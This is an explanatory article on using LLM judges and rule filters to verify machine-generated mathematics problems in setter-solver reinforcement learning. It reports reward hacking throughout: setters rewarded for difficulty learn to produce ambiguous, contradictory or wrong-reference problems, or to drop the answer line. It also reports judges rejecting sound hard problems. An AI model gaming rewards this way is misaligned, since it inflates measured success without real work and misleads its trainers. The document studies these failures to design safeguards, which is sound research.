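# LLM judges as reward verifiers for machine-generated problems

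## What does an LLM judge have to check in a generated problem?

A large language model (LLM) can write mathematics problems as well as solve them, and since 2025 several research groups have trained models on problems that another model wrote. Training usually rewards the writing model for hard problems and measures hardness by how often a solving model fails. But every solver fails on an unanswerable problem, so this measure alone cannot separate hard problems from broken ones. Each problem therefore has to be checked before it earns a reward. In a few fields, a computer program can do this exactly. In others, an LLM judge reads the problem and its proposed solution and returns a verdict, usually after fixed rules have removed the obvious failures.

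Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) give an example of a generated problem in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*. Their model turned an easy question, how many positive divisors 6! has, into the harder question of how many positive divisors of 10! are perfect squares. The prime factorisation of 10! is 2⁸ × 3⁴ × 5² × 7, and a divisor is a perfect square when all its exponents are even. That leaves five choices for the power of 2 (0, 2, 4, 6 or 8), three for the power of 3, two for the power of 5 and one for the power of 7, so the answer is 5 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 30.

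A judge has to confirm that the problem is valid (well-posed, unambiguous, and with enough information to fix its answer), that the solution is right, and that the stated answer is the correct and complete answer to this particular problem, a property called answer correspondence. Suppose a model turns "How many positive divisors does 10! have?" into "How many positive divisors of 10! are perfect squares?", whose answer is 30. The problem would be invalid if the model had instead asked for "the positive divisor of 10! that is a perfect square", because thirty numbers fit that description and no solution could fix that. The solution would be wrong if it miscounted the factors of 2, wrote 2⁷ instead of 2⁸, and arrived at 24. The failure that is probably easiest to miss is a solution that arrives at 270, the number of all positive divisors of 10!. Every line of its working is correct, but it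 answers the original question instead of the new one, so answer correspondence fails. Answer correspondence also fails when a problem asks for two quantities and the solution gives only one.

Problems can be unsound in ways other than ambiguity. In *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 2,147 model-written questions, and 848 were faulty. The largest group, 300 questions, contained contradictions, such as an integer x that is even and also equals 2k + 1. Another 171 had a single condition that broke the rules of its field, such as a negative area. In 115, necessary information was missing, such as the number of sides in a question about the sum of a polygon's interior angles. The other 262 had faults of wording or instruction, such as including their own answer in the text. The researchers deliberately picked questions that looked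 suspect, so these proportions don't show how often faults normally occur. In the raw output of models such as GPT-4o, fewer than 30% of questions were faulty.

### Setter, solver and verifier

The setter is the model that writes problems. Papers also call it a challenger, proposer or questioner, and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) calls it a Conjecturer. In many systems the setter also supplies a reference solution, and the problem and solution form a problem-reference pair. The solver is the model that attempts the problem, which it does ten times in Lai and colleagues' experiments. The pass rate is the share of attempts that match the reference answer, and a low pass rate is treated as a sign of difficulty. The verifier decides whether the pair is fit to use.

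A language model writes by repeatedly assigning probabilities to the possible next fragments of text (tokens) and picking one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a number of outputs, the judge scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of high-scoring outputs become more probable and those of low-scoring outputs less so. Because the score doesn't identify which sentence was responsible for it, whatever the high-scoring outputs have in common tends to become more frequent, whether that is an elegant construction or a defect that the judge overlooks.

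Lai and colleagues train their setter with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The setter receives one starting problem and writes, say, eight new pairs from it. The algorithm averages the eight rewards and measures how far each pair's reward is above or below that average, relative to the spread of rewards in the group. Training makes pairs above the average more likely and pairs below it less likely, and every token in a pair gets the same credit or blame. Lai and colleagues sample eight outputs per prompt, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports sixteen and *DeepSeekMath* used sixty-four.

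Because of this comparison, a wrongly accepted pair does the most damage when the judge accepts few others in the group. Suppose for simplicity that the reward is 1 for an accepted pair and 0 for a rejected one. If the judge accepts all eight pairs, or rejects all eight, every reward equals the average and the setter learns nothing from the group. If the judge rejects seven pairs and wrongly accepts the eighth, the bad pair's reward is far above the average. Training then reinforces that pair more than four times as strongly as it would reinforce an accepted pair in a group where the judge accepted six.

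Verifiers come in two kinds. A hard verifier is an exact computation. For indefinite integrals, the setter supplies a function and its proposed antiderivative, and a program differentiates the antiderivative and checks that the result matches the function. One of Lai and colleagues' generated problems asks for the integral of (eˣ(2x + 1) − 1) / (2√x). Differentiating √x(eˣ − 1) gives that expression, so a pair with this reference passes. The check shows both that the problem has an answer and that the reference is correct. Other hard verifiers include test cases for programs, which DeepSeek-R1's training used, and the compiler of the proof language Lean, which checks the solver's proofs in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*.

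Most mathematics written in ordinary language has no such test. A soft verifier relies on an LLM's judgment instead, usually after a rule filter has rejected malformed outputs and near-copies. It can be applied to almost any problem, but it makes errors, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. This is called reward hacking: the model raises its measured reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. The DeepSeek-R1 team did not use neural reward models (networks trained to score outputs, similar to prompted LLM judges) for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training.

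### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can accept something bad or reject something good, and a single accuracy figure hides which of the two it does. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong or invalid items that the judge accepts. The true-positive rate is the share of good items that it accepts. Shen and colleagues' results for one judge, the model DeepSeek-R1 following a five-step checking procedure, give the following counts:

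| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid questions | 895 | 404 | 1,299 |
| Invalid questions | 137 | 711 | 848 |

The judge accepted 895 of 1,299 valid questions, a true-positive rate of 69%, and 137 of 848 invalid ones, a false-positive rate of 16%. Invalid questions made up 13% of the 1,032 it accepted, but that figure depends on the share of valid questions it was given. If only one question in ten had been valid, a judge with the same two rates would have accepted about twice as many invalid questions as valid ones. A setter early in its training can easily produce a high share of invalid questions, so the two rates are more informative than the share of accepted questions that were valid on some benchmark.

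### Three jobs that share one name

Researchers use "LLM-as-a-judge" for tasks in which the judge receives different inputs. A judge of generated problems receives a problem and the setter's solution, and must decide whether the pair is sound. An answer-checking judge receives a solver's answer and a reference answer, and decides whether they agree. A reference-free judge receives a question and an answer, and decides whether the answer is right without a trusted answer to compare it against.

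Answer-checking is mostly matching, and current models do it well. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 human-labelled answers, half of them correct. The best judge was right 95.9% of the time. A widely used rule-based program was right 67% of the time, largely because it handles multiple-choice and free-text answers badly. The judges' remaining errors were often clerical, such as marking an answer wrong because it listed the right values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified.

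Judges are less accurate without a reference answer. In the same study, Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9% when the reference was removed, where guessing would score 50%. Eleven of the twelve models tested this way lost between 5.6 and 19 points, and the twelfth scored below chance even with the reference. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, found a similar pattern with a much stronger model, using questions about solar-cell research whose answers they had computed from a database. Given the computed answer, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 0.1% of wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of right ones. Without it, the model accepted 11.1% of wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of right ones. The small Qwen3-8B accepted 17% of wrong answers with the computed answer and 58% without it. These questions are especially hard to judge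 without a reference, since many ask for medians or counts over a large body of papers, which nobody could verify by reading the answer. A mathematics problem normally contains everything needed to solve it, so the *VerifyBench* figures are the better guide here.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) proposes that a judge without a reference answer has, in effect, to solve the problem again. In its model, the judge forms its own answer, which is right with some probability, and bases its verdict on whether the candidate answer agrees. A judge that cannot solve the problem therefore has little basis for a verdict. The account covers only tasks with a single answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence, and it clearly does not fit some problems. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained models on a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to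 reach a target. Making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes some search, while checking that (7 × 3) − 2 equals 19 takes two steps of arithmetic. How far a judge can be trusted without a reference answer therefore depends a good deal on whether it can check an answer without solving the problem.

The judge of a generated problem has no trusted answer, as in reference-free judging, but it must also check whether the problem makes sense. It has a worked solution to follow, which may help or mislead it. Another prominent error here is rejecting sound problems because they are hard. *FLAMES* (2025) ran an LLM solvability filter over 500 human-written competition problems, presumably nearly all solvable. The filter rejected 30% of them, close to the 31% of valid questions that Shen and colleagues' judge rejected. The rejection rate rose steadily with difficulty, from 14% at the easiest level to 49% at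 the hardest. A setter rewarded for difficulty will send the judge more and more of the hard problems that it tends to wrongly reject.

Results about LLM judges need to be interpreted in light of what the judge was given to check. A score of 95% on answer-checking is not evidence that a judge can recognise a contradictory problem. Similarly, a high false-positive rate in reference-free grading does not establish that the same model will have as high a rate when it has a full solution to inspect.

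### Why the setter's solution is not an answer key

An LLM judge has to check the setter's solution, because the setter can get its own problem wrong. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Questioning Language Models* that there is "no inherent reason to trust the proposer's solution over the solver's". Both models usually start as copies of the same pretrained model and are equally prone to error. In Lai and colleagues' integration experiments, where an exact check was available, only 30.6% of the setter's pairs passed at the start of reinforcement learning. By the end 75.5% passed, and about a quarter were still wrong or malformed.

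A wrong reference answer causes errors in every later step that relies on it. Suppose the setter asks how many square divisors 10! has and gives 24 as the answer. A solver that correctly finds 30 on every attempt has a pass rate of zero, so an easy problem looks extremely hard. If the solver is then trained on this problem and answer, it loses reward when it answers correctly.

A judge that checks answers against a wrong reference can make the pass rate even less predictable. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers in factual question sets with false ones and asked thirteen models to grade strictly against them. When the false answer was a random one of the same type, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same set. The judges often rejected answers that matched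 the reference because it contradicted what they had learned in training. It is unclear whether the same happens with mathematical answers. But if the reference is wrong, the pass rate no longer measures difficulty, whether the judge follows the reference and repeats the setter's mistake or grades by its own answer instead.

Even when the answer to a generated problem is known in advance, the problem itself needs checking. *ReverseMath* (2026) makes new problems by hiding a value in an existing one and asking the solver to recover it, so the hidden value is the right answer. An LLM must still check that the reversed problem has only one answer and does not give the hidden value away. For example, reversing "what is the square of −3?" produces a problem with two answers, because 3 and −3 both have the square 9.

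### From filters to setter-solver training

Early work on synthetic mathematics data mostly reworked problems that humans had written. MetaMath, for example, rephrased existing problems from several angles. Pipelines that wrote new problems screened them with heuristics. *SAND-Math* (2025) kept a question only if every sampled solution reached the same answer, which left 17,578 of 23,437 questions. Other researchers had begun to let models judge their own outputs. Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) turned a model's judgments of its own text into training data, and by May 2025 Simonds and colleagues had one 7-billion-parameter model generating integration problems, solving them and grading the solutions without an answer key. The idea of rewarding a setter for a solver's failures is older. Chen and colleagues trace it to 2017 work on asymmetric self-play, which OpenAI later applied to robotic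 manipulation. In 2025, researchers applied it to language models. Absolute Zero checked both tasks and answers by executing code, while R-Zero, which had no such check, treated its solver's most frequent answer as correct. Lai and colleagues' system, VHG, instead makes the setter's reward depend on a separate verifier.

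## What goes wrong when a problem writer is rewarded only for difficulty?

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a well-documented example of setter-solver training without a verifier. It started with two copies of one pretrained model and alternated between training the setter for five steps and the solver for fifteen, keeping the other model's weights fixed each time. The loop used no human-written problems or answers. With Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, three rounds raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.57 to 49.93. Performance dropped sharply in the fourth round, and later work traced part of the decline to the setter's questions.

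### How R-Zero scores a question

R-Zero prompts the setter to write a new competition-style problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and to give a final answer. The solver then answers the problem ten times, and R-Zero uses its most frequent answer, rather than the setter's, as the label it treats as correct.

The setter's reward depends on agreement, the share p of the ten answers that match the label:

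reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The reward is 0 when all ten answers match. It rises to 0.6 when seven match and peaks at 1 when five match, then falls to 0.2 when all ten differ. An output without the required question tags gets no reward, and questions worded like others in the same batch lose some of theirs.

Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with a result from learning theory. When every attempt is either right or wrong, the amount a solver can still learn from a question has a lower bound proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the solver is right. This bound is largest at p = ½. But R-Zero has no correct answers with which to estimate p, so it substitutes agreement among the solver's answers, which can be high even when those answers are wrong.

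After its turn at training, the setter writes 8,000 candidate questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and a filter keeps the questions with middling agreement. Huang and colleagues give the range as three to seven matching answers out of ten, while Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), who ran the released code for *Questioning the Questions*, give it as 0.3 to 0.8. The solver then trains on the remaining questions and earns a reward when its answer matches the label. Agreement thus determines both what the setter learns to write and what the solver trains on, and no step checks whether a question makes sense.

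### A question with two readings

Suppose the setter asks, "In how many ways can a teacher split six students into two teams of three?" The answer is 10 if the teams are interchangeable and 20 if one is the red team and the other the blue team. If five of the solver's answers are 10 and the other five are 20, agreement is 0.5, so this ambiguous question earns the highest possible reward and the filter keeps it. The program breaks the tie by picking one of the two answers as the label. In training, the solver then earns nothing for the other answer, even when it reasoned correctly from a reasonable reading.

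The split doesn't have to be exact. If each answer is equally likely to follow either reading, the question earns 0.75 on average and passes the 0.3–0.8 filter about 98% of the time. Chance also decides which answer becomes the label. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) note that when the two leading answers have similar vote shares, a fresh sample can reverse their order, and training can then reinforce errors from round to round. Their system keeps a question only if the leading answer beats the runner-up by a set ratio. That rule would remove the question about teams, but it would also remove a sound question on which the solver makes one particular mistake about half the time, which is probably a good question to practise on.

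Comparing several solvers doesn't obviously solve the problem either. Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, object that agreement among one solver's answers can reflect its biases, since a question may look easy only because the solver keeps giving the same wrong answer. They added a reward for disagreement among three solver variants (one Qwen model at two sampling temperatures, and a Llama model). After one round, the resulting solver scored 1.34 points higher than R-Zero's on competition mathematics and 0.6 points lower on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. But if the Qwen and Llama models tend to read an ambiguous question differently, their answers will disagree, and the setter will earn the extra reward for writing that question.

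### Rewarding failure directly

A simpler measure of difficulty is one minus the pass rate. Lai and colleagues use it, though only for pairs that their verifier has accepted. The table compares it with R-Zero's reward, assuming ten attempts at each question and no verifier:

| Question | The solver's ten answers | R-Zero's reward | One minus the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and easy | All correct | 0 | 0 |
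| Sound and moderately hard | Five correct, five different wrong answers | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two readings, with one as the reference | Five for each reading | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unanswerable | Ten different answers, none matching the reference | 0.2 | 1 |
| Sound and easy, with a wrong reference | All correct, none matching the reference | 0 | 1 |

R-Zero's reward offers some protection against two failures. A question that produces ten different answers earns little, and the filter discards it. R-Zero ignores the setter's own answer, so a wrong one does no harm. If the reward is instead one minus the pass rate, both failures earn the maximum, and the setter can produce them without any mathematical skill.

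Researchers who build such systems expect this kind of failure. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) reward their setter with one minus a judge's average score for the solver's answers. They warn that rewarding difficulty alone may lead to near-duplicate tasks or malformed outputs, so they add a format check and a repetition penalty. *RISE* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, warns of "pseudo-difficult but meaningless questions", including ones that the image cannot answer. Both papers offer these warnings as reasons for design choices, not as measurements, but measurements do exist for R-Zero.

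### How R-Zero's questions changed

The first problem Huang and colleagues noticed was that the labels were getting worse. They sampled 200 questions after each of three rounds and checked the labels against GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. The labels matched for 79% of questions after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. They concluded that the majority vote becomes less reliable as problems get harder.

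Majority votes can fail on sound questions. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains models on questions about videos, and a program computes the right answers. Across 7,420 groups of eight answers, a majority vote would have given the wrong label 52.5% of the time. In 14.8% of the groups, all eight answers chose the same wrong option, so requiring unanimity would not have caught these errors. The questions were multiple-choice, where wrong answers coincide more easily than in open-ended mathematics.

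Comparing R-Zero's labels with GPT-4o's answers also assumes that each question has a right answer, and Li and colleagues found that many did not. They sampled 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, judge whether each was valid. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five, a drop far larger than the margin of error of about seven points either way. Among the round-five questions that passed the agreement filter and were meant to train the solver, only 27.64% were judged valid.

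Huang and colleagues expected the filter to act as "an implicit quality control mechanism", because very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or ill-posed. This is reasonable for questions that produce ten scattered answers. But the filter also removes questions on which the solver's answers nearly always agree, and these are likely to be clear, valid and easy for the solver.

Many invalid questions produce two or three common answers instead of ten scattered ones. Suppose a question asks for the area of a right triangle with legs 6 and 8 and hypotenuse 12. No such triangle exists, since those legs require a hypotenuse of 10. A solver gets 24 if it uses only the legs, or about 21.3 if it uses all three sides and ignores the right angle. If most attempts take one of these two routes, agreement falls in the range that the filter keeps.

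The figures for round five imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one. For example, if 40 of 100 questions are valid and the filter keeps 17 of those and 44 of the 60 invalid ones, the valid share falls from 40% to 28%. The filter is also poorly suited to correcting the reward's mistakes, because both use the same measure. The setter has already learned to write questions that produce moderate agreement, whatever causes the disagreement.

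Even so, when Huang and colleagues removed the filter, R-Zero's average score fell from 49.07 to 47.35 in mathematics and from 31.15 to 26.69 in general reasoning. They took this as support for the quality-control explanation and suggested that the unfiltered data contained more ambiguous questions. Li and colleagues' measurements suggest instead that filtering raises the share of invalid questions. A filter can still help despite this if it removes questions that are too easy or too hard to teach the solver much.

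Li and colleagues continued the training for ten rounds. The share of valid questions did not fall steadily and was 49.0% in round ten, but by then the majority answer was right for only 2.06% of the valid questions. The solver's average on seven mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.10 in round three and ended at 34.60, below the 46.17 the model scored before training.

### What repairing the questions changed

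Something else could have caused both the rise in the share of invalid questions and the fall in the score. To test whether the invalid questions did harm, Li and colleagues built two training sets of 1,273 questions each. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set; the second set used versions repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol, which was instructed to stay in the same area of mathematics and change the difficulty as little as possible. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each set with GRPO.

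The two solvers improved at a similar pace early on and then diverged. The solver trained on the repaired set finished with an average of 49.91 across the seven benchmarks, 3.74 points above the untrained model's 46.17. The solver trained on the original set, in which 40% of the problems were invalid, finished with 46.54, a lasting gain of only 0.37 points.

This is fairly good evidence that invalid questions do harm, though both the diagnosis and the repair depend on one LLM. If GPT-5.6-Sol rejects sound problems for being hard, as the filter in *FLAMES* did, part of the measured fall in validity may only reflect R-Zero's questions getting harder. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because rewriting questions that were already sound should have had a much smaller effect in the repair experiment. But some of the 3.4-point difference may come from the strong model making questions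 clearer in other ways as it rewrote them.

Invalid questions are probably not the only cause of R-Zero's decline. Huang and colleagues looked for a level of label accuracy below which training fails and found none. Using Gemini to check the labels, they found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%. They suspect that training a model only on its own output reduces its diversity or amplifies its biases. Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's questions increasingly repeated a few types of exercise, which fits that explanation.

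### Kinds of bad output

Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Sol label 2,240 questions from the training sets of R-Zero's first five rounds, and it classed 1,317 as invalid. Of these, 28.9% contained a contradiction, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous, 13.7% lacked necessary information and 5.5% were poorly formed. They defined invalid broadly, to include open-ended questions that nobody could grade precisely and any question the model could not judge reliably.

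All of these are faults in the question. A setter that works from an existing problem (a seed) and supplies its own solution can fail in further ways. The instructions for Lai and colleagues' judge list several of them, including degenerate problems, wrong or incomplete answers, and copies of the seed. Wei and colleagues describe another, questions that grow longer without becoming mathematically richer. The examples below illustrate the main types:

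| Type | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | "How many positive divisors of 10! are" | The text breaks off before the question is complete. |
| Underspecified | "A train travels 120 km. How long does the journey take?" | The speed is missing. |
| Contradictory | "A right triangle has legs 6 and 8 and hypotenuse 12. Find its area." | Legs of 6 and 8 require a hypotenuse of 10. |
| Degenerate | "Which positive divisor of 10! is a multiple of 11?" Reference: no solution. | The question asks for something that does not exist. |
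| Wrong reference answer | "Convert the base-5 number 123 to base 2." Reference: 1111011. | The reference converts the decimal number 123. The right answer is 100110. |
| Trivial copy | "Find the number of positive divisors of 6!", written from the seed "How many positive divisors does 6! have?" | Only the wording is new. |
| Needlessly complicated | "In a harbour with 14 ships, a clerk writes down 6!. How many positive divisors does the clerk's number have?" | The story adds reading but no mathematics. |

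A degenerate problem can have a correct reference answer, such as "no solution". Lai and colleagues still instruct their judge to reject problems whose answer is "no solution", an empty set, undefined or impossible. This is probably because a setter can make almost any problem degenerate by adding an impossible condition, which a solver trying to compute a number will often miss. The rule also excludes some problems worth practising, since it can be hard to show that an equation has no whole-number solutions.

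Copying an easy seed problem earns little reward. In Lai and colleagues' training on general mathematics, the base model solved each seed problem at least 75% of the time, so an exact copy would earn only about 0.25. But a rejected pair earns 0, so if no check ruled out copying, a setter whose attempts at new problems mostly fail could reliably beat its group's average by copying. Copying a hard seed would earn much more because the copy is just as hard.

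Needless complication is harder to rule out, because the problem can still be valid and its reference correct. One of Lai and colleagues' examples of a challenging generated problem has this fault. The seed problem is to find tan((A − B)/2) × tan(C/2) in a triangle ABC where tan((B − C)/2) × tan(A/2) = 1/29 and tan((C − A)/2) × tan(B/2) = 1/27. The setter keeps the same quantity to find but adds a condition on two of the sides, a/13 = b/15.

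By the law of tangents, each of these products equals the difference of two sides divided by their sum. The first equals (b − c)/(b + c). The seed's two conditions therefore already fix the ratio of the sides a, b and c at 13 : 15 : 14, and the added condition adds no information. The answer to both versions is −1/14. The new version is if anything easier, because its added condition gives the answer directly, as (13 − 15)/(13 + 15). Yet none of Qwen3-4B-Base's sampled attempts solved it, so with a correct reference it would earn the full reward for difficulty.

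## How are fixed rules and an LLM judge combined into one reward?

In VHG, the setter's reward combines the verifier's decision with the solver's pass rate:

reward = 1 − pass rate, if the verifier accepts the pair

reward = 0, if the verifier rejects the pair

The verifier can act as a gate, which sets the whole reward to zero when an output fails its check instead of subtracting points. If the verifier accepts a problem, the reward is 0.7 when the solver gets it right in three attempts out of ten, and zero when the solver always gets it right. If the verifier rejects the problem, the reward is zero however often the solver fails, so an unanswerable question is no longer rewarded as long as the verifier detects it.

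### The training loop

A setter can learn from a gate only if some of its pairs pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a language-model agent, describes a gate that stopped reward hacking but warns that a gate almost nothing passes leaves nothing to learn from. In GRPO with groups of eight, if 30% of a setter's pairs pass, about 94% of groups contain at least one accepted pair. If only 1% pass, about 8% of groups do, and in the rest all eight rewards are zero.

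Lai and colleagues remedy this by first training the setter to imitate good examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For general mathematics, they had a DeepSeek chat model write harder variants of competition problems, starting from 5,000 seed problems. They kept 1,892 examples that an LLM judge had approved and trained the setter on 1,513 of them.

Reinforcement learning then starts from a set of 1,711 easy seed problems. Each round has five steps:

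1. The program draws a seed, and the setter writes a new problem and a solution from it.
2. The verifier accepts or rejects the pair.
3. If the verifier accepts, the solver makes several attempts at the problem without seeing the seed or the reference solution. The program compares each final answer with the reference and computes the pass rate. Rejected pairs skip this step, which saves computation.
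4. The program computes the reward for each pair and updates the setter with GRPO.
5. The accepted pairs, after further filtering and the removal of duplicates, form a pool of training problems. The solver trains on this pool and earns a reward when its answer matches the reference.

The verifier therefore affects both models, because a rejected pair never reaches the solver.

For integrals, SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, carries out step 2 by checking the answer exactly through differentiation. Lai and colleagues tested the checker by replacing correct answers to human-written integrals with wrong ones, and it accepted none of the wrong answers. For general mathematics, step 2 uses a rule filter followed by an LLM judge.

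### What the rules reject

The setter has to write in a fixed layout: a plan of under 60 words, then the problem, then a solution of under 300 words. The solution must end with exactly one final answer inside a LaTeX command that draws a box around it. Because of this layout, a program can test several things without understanding any mathematics. The rule filter rejects:

- malformed outputs, such as one with no problem statement
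- solutions with no boxed answer, or with more than one
- near-copies of the seed
- degenerate final answers, such as "no solution".

The rule about boxed answers blocks perhaps the easiest way for a setter to exploit the reward. If the reference contains no answer, no attempt by the solver can match it, so the pass rate is zero. Without the rule, the setter could earn the full reward by leaving out the one line that gives the answer.

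Persuasive wording cannot change the result of a fixed rule, and fixed rules take almost no compute to run. In one large run, the trained setter produced 400,000 outputs, and 270,064 distinct problems remained after the rule filter. But a rule filter can only check that the solution gives one answer in the right place. It cannot check whether the answer is correct, such as whether 10! has 30 square divisors.

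### The judge's five verdicts

The judge receives the seed problem, the seed's solution, the new problem and the new solution. It writes a short paragraph of reasoning and then returns five verdicts, each true or false:

| Verdict | When the judge should return "true" |
|---|---|
| Valid problem | The problem is well-posed and unambiguous, has enough information to fix its answer, and is not degenerate. |
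| Valid solution | The solution correctly solves the new problem, and the boxed answer matches the working. |
| Complete final answer | The boxed answer covers every quantity that the problem asks for. |
| Anchored to the seed | The problem is still recognisably related to the seed. |
| Not a trivial copy | The problem differs from the seed by some real mathematical change. |

VHG accepts a pair only if it passes the rule filter and all five verdicts are true. A pair that fails any of these checks gets no partial credit.

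Requiring five positive verdicts lowers the false-positive rate, but it also makes the judge reject more sound pairs, because a single mistaken verdict is enough to fail one. If each verdict wrongly came out false for 5% of sound pairs, and these mistakes were independent, the judge would accept only 77% of sound pairs. The mistakes are probably not independent, because all five verdicts follow from the same short paragraph, and a judge that has misread the problem may well get several of them wrong together.

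Two of the verdicts, valid solution and complete final answer, cover whether the answer matches the question. A solution that answers the seed's question instead of the new one should fail on valid solution, and a solution that gives only one of two requested quantities should fail on complete final answer.

The verdicts that compare the new problem with the seed are more lenient. The judge's instructions allow small changes to constants or framing and accept any real mathematical change as enough. The setter's instructions are stricter. They forbid merely swapping constants and call for at least one extra step of reasoning, but only the judge's standard affects the reward. A setter that changes 6! to 10! and asks for the number of divisors has arguably violated its instructions, but the judge may still accept the pair.

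Lai and colleagues tell the judge not to require the new problem to be harder, because the solver already measures difficulty. An easy variant can therefore pass the gate and still receive very little reward. The anchoring verdict helps keep the generated problems varied. Lai and colleagues use varied seeds for this purpose, but a setter free to ignore its seed could write the same high-reward problem every time.

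### Different judges for the setter and the solver

Lai and colleagues use DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge during setter training. To select problems for the solver, they use GPT-5.4 and limit its responses to 512 tokens. That is enough to comment on a short solution, but probably not to write a new solution to a hard problem.

In setter training, the solver attempts only problems that the judge has accepted. For the solver's training data, the solver instead attempts every candidate first, and the judge sees only problems with a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.9. One likely reason for this order is cost, since the solver is a small model running on the researchers' own hardware. Removing near-duplicates from the 270,064 problems left 230,532, of which 107,398 fell within the pass-rate range. GPT-5.4 then checked 46,080 of those and accepted 20,670, or 45%.

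That is a low rate for pairs that had already passed the rule filter and whose reference the solver had matched at least once. Some of them came from early in the setter's training, when it presumably made more mistakes. GPT-5.4 may also have rejected many sound problems, or DeepSeek V3.2 may have let through errors that the setter then learned to repeat. The acceptance rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Using a second model offers some protection because it may catch flaws that the first missed, but this protects only the solver's data, since the setter has already received its reward from DeepSeek V3.2.

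### One seed and five outputs

The table below shows how the reward works when the seed is "How many positive divisors does 6! have?" and the generated question is "How many positive divisors of 10! are perfect squares?" In this hypothetical example, the solver answers the generated question correctly in six out of ten attempts and never gives 24 or 270, and the judge makes no mistakes.

| Output | Reference | Pass rate | Reward without the gate | What rejects it | Reward with the gate |
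|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pair: the generated question | 30 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Nothing | 0.4 |
| Wrong reference: the same question | 24 | 0 | 1 | Valid solution | 0 |
| Underspecified: "How many positive divisors of n! are perfect squares?" | 30 | 0 | 1 | Valid problem | 0 |
| Copy: "What is the number of positive divisors of 6!?" | 30 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Rule filter, or not a trivial copy | 0 |
| Double answer: the generated question | 30 and 270, both boxed | 0.6 or 0 | 0.4 or 1 | Rule filter | 0 |

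Without the gate, the pair with the wrong reference and the pair missing the value of n each receive two and a half times the reward of the sound pair. The reward for the pair with the double answer depends on which box the grading program happens to read. If it reads the first, it compares the solver's answers with 30; if it reads the last, it compares them with 270 and finds no matches. With the gate, only the sound pair receives a nonzero reward.

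The example also shows why the judge has to read the solution as well as the answer. The seed's answer is 30 too, because 6! = 2⁴ × 3² × 5 has 5 × 3 × 2 divisors. The two counts must agree because the square divisors of 10! are exactly the squares of the divisors of 6!. A setter that copied the seed's solution would therefore get the right number without solving the new problem, and comparing final answers would not reveal this. A rule that rejected every output with the same answer as its seed would catch the copy, but it would also reject the sound pair.

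### Why a gate instead of a weighted sum

The obvious alternative is to give points for validity and points for difficulty and add them up:

reward = w × validity + (1 − w) × (1 − pass rate)

Here validity is 1 for an accepted pair and 0 for a rejected one, and w is the weight on validity. With w = 0.3, the sound pair in the table earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. The pair with the wrong reference earns 0.7 even though the judge rejected it, so the setter would still earn more by writing broken problems.

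A larger weight corrects this ranking. At w = 0.5, the sound pair gets 0.7 and the broken one gets 0.5. But the sum still gives rejected pairs different rewards. If all eight pairs in a group are invalid, the ones the solver fails most often get the highest rewards, and GRPO trains the setter to produce more like them. Under the gate, all eight get zero and the setter gets no training signal from the group, which is a much better outcome.

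Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) give two arguments for a gate in *Confucius3-Math*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve Chinese school mathematics problems, and an output could earn a reward for correctness only if it had the right format and did not repeat itself. First, they argue that models learn a required format early in training, after which every output gets the format bonus and it no longer has any practical effect. Second, they treat both checks as hard requirements because, in real use, they could not accept a correct answer that failed either one.

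The argument about early learning does not apply to validity, which setters master slowly if at all. In Lai and colleagues' integration experiments, about a quarter of the pairs still failed at the end of training. The argument from hard requirements still applies, because a wrong reference makes a problem unfit for training, however difficult the problem is.

Wu and colleagues also found that a gate protects only the text it checks. When they checked the model's answers for repetition but not the reasoning before them, repetition appeared in the reasoning and gradually spread to the answers, until training collapsed irreversibly.

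Experimental evidence also counts against adding the rewards together, though it comes from training models to solve problems rather than generate them. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded models both for correct answers and for short ones. They tested a small Qwen model on finding the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. When trained only on correctness, the model worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. When trained on the sum of the two rewards, it gave the wrong answer, 1, in 8 tokens without showing any working.

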